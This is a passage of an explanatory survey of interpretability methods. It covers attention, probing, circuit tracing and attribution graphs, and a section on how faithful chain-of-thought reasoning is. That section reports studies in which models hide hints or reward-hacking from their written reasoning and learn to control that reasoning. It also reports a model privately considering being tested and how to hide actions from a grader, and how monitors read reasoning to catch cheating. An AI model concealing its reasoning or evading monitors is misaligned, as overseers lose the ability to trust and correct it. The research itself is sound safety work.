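where Cₗ(xⱼ) is sense l of the word at position j and each α is a weight of zero or more. A linear step turns o(i) into word scores, so a given sense always favours the same words, and the context determines only by how much. Hewitt and colleagues found a sense of many profession words that carried gender stereotypes, and turning it down reduced the bias in the model's choice of pronouns. The weights α come from an ordinary transformer, however, so the model shows which senses it used but not why it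 gave them those weights. It needed 170 million parameters to match a standard model with 124 million.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. A person could follow some of these parts completely. But such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model with the same ability, which rules out the method for the largest models.

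### What attention shows

Gilpin and colleagues also count attention as a form of explanation. Attention weights show which information can pass from one part of a network to another, although they are not trained to be readable. Some researchers compare the weights with records of where people look in a picture. A close match makes the weights more plausible as an explanation, but not more faithful, because a network can give weight to the same regions people look at and use the information there differently.

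In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched for different attention weights that would leave a trained text classifier's prediction almost unchanged. They often found some, so the original weights could not be the only explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the results varied by dataset. On some datasets, even giving every word equal weight hardly reduced accuracy. Attention explains little in those cases, but it may explain more in others.

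A developer can also use an explanation to change what a network learns. Gilpin and colleagues describe work by Ross and colleagues, who adjust a network's sensitivity to its input during training so that the network is "right for the right reasons". For Ribeiro and colleagues' winter photographs, this would mean penalising large gradients on the snow. The explanation still comes from the gradients and has all their limits, but it now affects how the network answers.

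### Sentences written after the decision

Other systems write a sentence giving a reason for their answer. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) trained a network to identify a bird and give a reason, such as its long white neck and red eye. Systems like this learn from large collections of sentences written by people, so training rewards them for writing what a person would write, which need not be what led to the network's answer.

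Gilpin and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about pictures and explains each answer by writing a text and highlighting part of the picture. People rated both kinds of explanation highly for trust and quality. But the system produces them after it has chosen the answer, and uses the answer as part of the input, so the explanation cannot have influenced the decision. At best, it describes evidence in the picture that supports the answer, which is still useful to someone who wants to check it.

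One remedy is to generate the explanation before the label. Camburu and colleagues (2018) tried this in *e-SNLI*, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one of their systems, a first network writes an explanation and a second network picks the label from that explanation alone, which slightly lowers accuracy. Certain phrasings still go with certain labels whatever the content, so the second network can learn to pick the label from the phrasing.

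### Reasoning written before the answer

The most widely used self-explanation today is the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Because it comes first, this reasoning can affect the answer. Unlike the second network in *e-SNLI*, though, a language model still has access to the original question, so its answer need not depend on the reasoning.

The written reasoning sometimes matters because a transformer uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to write something. When it writes an intermediate result, that token goes back in as input, and the next pass through the layers can start from there. Suppose someone hides a coin under one of five cups and describes 300 swaps. If following each swap requires the result of the one before, and the layers can handle only 20 swaps per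 pass, the model has to write down where the coin is along the way. If there are only three swaps, it can work out the answer in one pass, and the written reasoning may play no part in reaching it.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or put a mistake in it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It often changed on algebra problems but rarely on easy science questions. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length brought no improvement over having no reasoning, so for those models any benefit came from the content of the text and not just the extra computation.

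Even if a model's answer depends on its stated reasons, those reasons may leave out other things the answer depends on. They may also misdescribe how the model did a step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of an addition describes carrying the one, although the model worked out the sum differently.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations omit what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts biased toward a particular answer. For example, a user suggested an answer, or the right answer to every worked example was option A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, but only one of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer mentioned the bias.

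The other explanations gave reasons that sounded relevant. When asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible, a model normally said yes, because the phrase refers to the 18-yard box. When option A was favoured, the model changed its explanation to fit the answer and said the phrase belonged to another sport.

These models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models that had such training. They asked each question with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. They counted how often the chain of thought mentioned using the hint, and adjusted for answers that might have changed by chance. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an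 answer hidden in file metadata and a message saying that the answer came from unauthorised access.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, and both did so less often on harder questions. Training the Claude model further to get right answers raised its rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, models learned to earn rewards by choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They did this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

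The steps a model writes may be correct even when it leaves out the hint, so these rates do not mean that three quarters of written reasoning is false. Hint experiments show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but they provide much less evidence about calculations that a model cannot do without writing. A hint takes almost no work to use, so the model has no need to write about it. METR, a group that tests AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work something out to get the answer from the hint, it nearly always wrote out the work.

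### How much stays unwritten in 2026

That last protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of tests on the model, reports that Astra can do many more tasks with no chain of thought than earlier models could, including tasks that call for an immediate number. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. (The setting that turns reasoning off is not available to customers.)

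OpenAI also measured what a reader can learn from the reasoning Astra does write. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it. The score depends on two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. Astra's chains of thought scored lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence, and to more cases of empty or nearly empty reasoning. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more.

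In a test on health questions called "Patient Opinion", a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the change, much like the explanations that Turpin and colleagues collected. Oddly, Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. The chain of thought therefore doesn't always disclose more than the final answer, and a reader should check both.

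Models can also shape their reasoning on request, which makes it a less trustworthy record. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Six months later, OpenAI's system card for Astra described the model as significantly better at this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had the ability earlier. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that it has very strong control over its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

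Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating on tasks also affected the written reasoning. As Cheng quotes the report, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, though it still disclosed nearly two thirds of them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

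Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki about AI, the system card reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In a few training episodes, it also reasoned, without writing it down, about how a grader would score its work, and once about how to hide actions from the grader. These findings rely on tools that interpret activations, which make mistakes, so the 29% is an estimate, though nobody could have made it from the written reasoning alone.

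### Why people still read it

An incomplete chain of thought can still help catch misbehaviour, because one incriminating sentence is enough for a monitor and models often write one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught 95% of a model's attempts to cheat on coding tasks when it had access to the reasoning, compared with 60% when it had only the actions.

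In the newer tests, monitors that read Astra's reasoning also did substantially better than monitors limited to its actions and final outputs. According to OpenAI, this matters most for subtle faults. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability, but its reasoning might. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. If it can't, reading the reasoning still helps most on tasks that Astra can't do without writing its reasoning out.

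Supporters disagree about how long this will last. In 2025, researchers from several AI companies and institutes called the chain of thought a "fragile" opportunity because changes in training or design could remove it. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI promised more monitoring of Astra's reasoning while its own tests showed that this reasoning had become much harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

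Astra's design is another worry. It uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing a token. In the cups example, this lets the model follow more swaps before it has to write anything down. OpenAI is quite confident that the design isn't what made Astra better at controlling its reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer wrote any reasoning that people could read. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

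## Tracing the computation through the components

A network turns an input into an output only through interactions between its components. Some researchers therefore want to explain outputs and internal contents together. They look for *circuits*, which are sets of connected components that carry out a particular computation. This approach doesn't depend on the model's own descriptions of its reasoning.

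### The case for a joint explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare the features inside a language model to the cells of an organism. They argue that finding the features is only a start, because "we need to know how they interact". The idea goes back to 2020, when Chris Olah and others treated circuits as features joined by weights. Barez and colleagues add that labels for features describe activations in isolation, while much of a model's behaviour comes from several components working together across layers.

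In the toy wolf network, the equation y = 2·h1 + h2 + 0·h3 connects the two kinds of explanation because it shows how much each labelled unit adds to the score.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares understanding a neural network to understanding a mind. One can study a mind through the brain's chemistry, through its owner's behaviour, or at a level in between, which the neuroscientist David Marr called algorithmic. Researchers can measure and change every activation in a neural network exactly, which they can't do in a brain, so they can hold claims about a network's algorithm to a very high standard. Geiger and colleagues think they need to, because otherwise they may tell "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

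### Activation patching

The basic test is activation patching, which finds the components that make two inputs come out differently:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a snowy picture with pointed ears and one without. In the toy network, these score 3 and 1.
2. Run the network on both and save every activation.
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the second.
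4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how the output changes.
5. Repeat for every other component.

Overwriting h1 lowers the score from 3 to 1, which is the whole difference between the two pictures' scores. Overwriting h2 doesn't change the score, because h2 is 1 in both pictures. Yet without h2, a picture with only snow would score 0. Patching finds only the components that cause the difference in output between the two chosen inputs, so a badly chosen pair can hide an important component.

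Noising puts activations from the altered input into the original run, and denoising does the reverse. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), noising finds every component of a chain that works like a logical AND, while denoising finds only its output. For example, the unit h1 turns on only when a picture has both snow and ears. If we start with a picture that has both, removing either one turns h1 off, so noising finds both. If we start with a blank picture, restoring only one leaves h1 at 0, so denoising finds neither.

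### When an algorithm explains a network

Patching shows which components matter, but not whether a proposed account of what they do is right. Geiger and colleagues test such accounts using the theory of *causal abstraction*. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if replacing a state in the algorithm and replacing the corresponding state in the network have matching effects.

For the toy network, the algorithm could have two intermediate variables:

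- A = 1 if there are both snow and pointed ears, otherwise 0
- S = 1 if there is snow, otherwise 0
- score = 2A + S

Match A with h1 and S with h2. Now take a base picture with snow alone and a source picture with snow and ears. In the algorithm, replace A with its value for the source, which gives 2·1 + 1 = 3. In the network, replace h1 with its value for the source, which also gives 3. This is an *interchange intervention*, and the share of matches is the usual measure of success:

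interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which both give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

The toy algorithm scores 100%. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, because swaps can create states that no picture produces, such as A = 1 with S = 0. In both the algorithm and the network, that state gives a score of 2.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an algorithm with 100% accuracy is an exact abstraction of the network, and that one with lower accuracy is an approximate abstraction that may still be faithful enough to count as an explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as its measure of faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues show that the theory also covers LIME. LIME's proxy model has an input and an output but no intermediate variables, so only its outputs can be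 compared with the network's.

In a large network, a variable may correspond to a direction instead of a unit, and researchers then swap only the part of the activations that lies along that direction. Distributed alignment search learns suitable directions automatically. But researchers still have to propose the algorithms, and they have no systematic way to choose which to try.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

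The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Ann". All these sentences can be completed by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the other. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the right name's average lead across all of them was 3.56.

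To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which changes what one head passes directly to chosen later components and leaves its other effects alone. They took the replacement activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names. Starting at the output, they looked for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads:

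| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token | 9 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Make the name they attend to less likely |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

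The labels in the last column are claims about representation, and Wang and colleagues tested some of them separately. When they passed names through a name mover, the same name came out among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the preference for the right name by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

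Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit. To test *faithfulness*, they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average, and the circuit kept 87% of the 3.56. To test *minimality*, they checked whether each head in the circuit was needed, and every one had an effect of at least 1% in some test.

The GPT-2 circuit failed the hardest test of *completeness*. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. An explanation that includes only one would be faithful but incomplete, because it implies that the model would fail without that circuit, when in fact the model would still work. The GPT-2 circuit did well when heads were removed at random or by type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal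 made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect, so the circuit leaves out something important. It also covers only attention heads, although the model cannot do the task if all the feed-forward blocks after the first are removed.

Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned "Ann" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one that mentioned "Tom" did not raise it. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

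### How attribution graphs work

An attention head can have many unrelated roles, so later work builds circuits from smaller parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. They construct it as follows:

1. Train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later one.
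2. For the chosen prompt, add the transcoder's remaining errors back in as "error nodes" and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the original output.
3. Calculate the links between features.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
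6. Suppress or add features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

With x(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ, the transcoder's features and its imitation of the block's output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Because of the fixed attention weights, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so the link from feature s to feature t is simply

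A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. All the links into a feature add up to its input. This is the same kind of accounting as an attribution to pixels, but it covers every step on the way as well. Removing minor features typically shrinks a graph to about a tenth of its nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

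Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues used an interchange intervention, suppressing the Texas features and adding the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it first identifies the state and then its capital.

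### How the model adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got this, its explanation is that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But in the attribution graph, one path leads from features for the approximate size of the two numbers to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another leads from features for a final 6 and a final 9 to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, and no feature in the graph represents carrying a 1.

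Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the path for size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. They warn against reading too much into the exact number, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the expected 92. The graph captures only part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out carrying, but the evidence for the parallel paths is much better than the evidence for the model's own description.

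Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, which training did not have to connect. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through a process that rewarded right answers.

The graph also includes "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These are necessary because a single feature cannot detect a particular sum directly. Its input is a weighted sum, so for any feature f, before the threshold,

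f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If f is positive for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the right side must be positive too, so f is also positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also activate for some other sums unless it was built from intermediate features.

The model also uses the same lookup feature outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Neither an attribution to the input tokens of the original sum nor the model's own account of it would have revealed this shared feature.

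Labelling the parts was difficult even here. Ameisen and colleagues mistook the feature for 6 plus 9 for a detector of sums ending in 5 when they looked only at ordinary text. They found the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list of inputs exists for features that deal with, say, refusing a request.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, complain that the field relies on compelling case studies that are hard to compare or generalise. In their contest, entrants predict, partly from a model's internals, whether the model would still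 solve an olympiad problem after the problem was changed. A simple probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Circuit methods have not yet been shown to do better on a test of this kind.

The method has a serious gap in explaining attention. It fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. For example, if a story mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. Likewise, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

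Error nodes are another gap, since the graph doesn't explain where they come from. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its cause because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, so a graph of its answer about a familiar name would not normally show them.

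The transcoder may also reach the right activations by different steps than the original model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over more layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains. Anthropic has since released tools for making these graphs, so researchers elsewhere can look for counterexamples in open models.

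### Two networks with the same answers

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Consider a second toy network:

- g1 = max(0, s − e)
- g2 = max(0, s + e − 1)
- y = g1 + 3·g2

It gives the same score as the first network for every picture, but its units are different:

| Snow (s) | Ears (e) | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
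| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the original, the h network, snow earns a point and ears add a bonus. The g network has one unit for snow without ears and another for snow with ears, and they are never active together. Nobody could tell the networks apart from their scores for these pictures. Interventions can. For a picture with snow and ears, setting h2 to zero lowers the score from 3 to 2, while setting g1 to zero changes nothing. (The networks also differ on fractions. If s and e are both 0.5, the h network gives 0.5 and the g network gives 0.)

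So far this favours looking inside. But the h network on its own also allows both accounts. Its last line, leaving out the collar, can be rewritten as

2·h1 + h2 = (h2 − h1) + 3·h1

If we pair h2 − h1 (the direction for snow without ears) with g1, and h1 with g2, then the h network also follows the g network's algorithm, and every swap gives matching results. Distributed alignment search would rule out this account because it allows only directions at right angles to each other, and these two are not. That restriction comes from the method, not from the network itself.

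### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of those 85, they then listed every way to interpret its units as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that fitted the activations. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. In the other search, they started with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for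 each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

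Some of these circuits may be others with a few spare units attached, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest did not single out one explanation. A fairer objection is that the networks and tasks are tiny. A language model does thousands of things with the same components, and the results for several gates suggest that this should narrow the choice of explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

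### Many circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied. They looked for sets of connections, or edges, that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. Their search learns which edges to keep by minimising

L = L_fidelity + λₛ·L_sparsity + λ꜀·L_complete + λₒ·L_overlap

The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, use few edges and leave little of the ability to do it in the rest of the network. The last term is new and penalises edges that an earlier circuit used.

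Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either, which is close to what chance would produce. After 20 runs, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Even without the overlap penalty, 20 runs had only 20 edges in common. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

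Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because the model's preference for one name over another is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges, so a huge number of different subsets add up to nearly the same total, and any total that favours the right name counts as a success.

That argument also suggests a limit on what the result means. A circuit that works with everything else switched off is sufficient for the task, but the model may not normally rely on it. Similarly, if a committee passes a motion by 90 votes to 10, many small groups of members could have passed it alone, but that doesn't mean the committee made its decision in many separate ways. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation.

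Their smallest circuit has only three edges, running from the input through the first feed-forward block and a single attention head to the output, yet it is right 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified this head, number 7 in layer 10, as a negative name mover, which makes names *less* likely. A plausible explanation is that, with its other inputs cut off, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence and lowers a name's score each time the name appears. The repeated name's score then falls twice as much as the other's, so the circuit favors the right name. If so, the three edges solve the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

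How much the circuits overlap also depends on how success is defined. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to get the name right, and by 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. A stricter standard of faithfulness therefore rules out some of the alternatives, but far from all.

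### Can researchers do without a single account?

Other work from 2026 also finds that circuits vary, but within limits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found with different but defensible choices of method, such as how to word the prompts or how to remove a component. These circuits had an instability score of 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a circuit for subject-verb agreement in the model Gemma 2B that is highly consistent between English and Spanish.

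A circuit can be consistent across examples of a task without being specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent within a task, but removing them damaged other tasks just as much. Removing circuits made of single units mainly hurt the intended task, but few of the same units recurred from one example to the next. The paper raises the question of whether a circuit should be a "soft" set of components that varies with the input.

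*CIRCUS* (2026) reports how a circuit varies by repeating the search under many settings and sorting edges into a core that nearly always appears, a contingent group and noise. Its evidence so far comes from models with one to two billion parameters and short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when someone swaps a few of the examples used to find it. Both methods make a circuit more reproducible, but an edge could recur in every search because the searches share a bias.

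Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria that require a full causal abstraction to account for all of the network's states and a justification for leaving any component out of the explanation. Chen and colleagues don't expect any method to find *the* mechanism for a task, but they consider circuits meaningful as examples of how a model can do it.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more pragmatic answer, that several accounts can be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. This works well for the h network. Someone who wants to remove the bonus for ears could use the first account and change 2A + S to S, or use the other and lower the value of snow with ears from 3 points to 1. Either way, the weight on h1 goes from 2 to 0.

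## Whether the network uses what its components contain

The toy wolf network *encodes* the collar, because a probe can read it from h3 without error, but the network doesn't *use* it, because h3 has no effect on any score. A representation explanation can therefore be correct about what a network encodes without explaining how the network reaches its answers.

Four studies from 2019 to 2023 established how far the information a network encodes can differ from the information it uses. The models they examined are obsolete, but the methods they criticised are still in use.

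### A probe that learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model older than BERT. For their control task, they used random labels from the same 45, and each word kept its label in every sentence. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

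selectivity = (accuracy on real labels) − (accuracy on random labels)

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

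*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the control may be a trivial task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe would count as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the total information needed to transmit the probe and the labels, which penalises memorising without requiring a separate control.

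Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections, but adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and all 50 real probes in its main results beat them.

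### Properties the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a standard dataset, they kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from one network's activations, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

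Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the embeddings started as random numbers instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but remained above chance and about equal.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a synthetic version without natural language. The inputs were strings of a's and b's, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it considerably better than chance. Networks with smaller representations encoded less of this information, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason. Training also puts little pressure on a network to remove information that doesn't hurt its performance.

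### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

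| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
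| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest cases. Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, although six is a very small sample. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves almost nothing, and random deletion was nearly as harmful.

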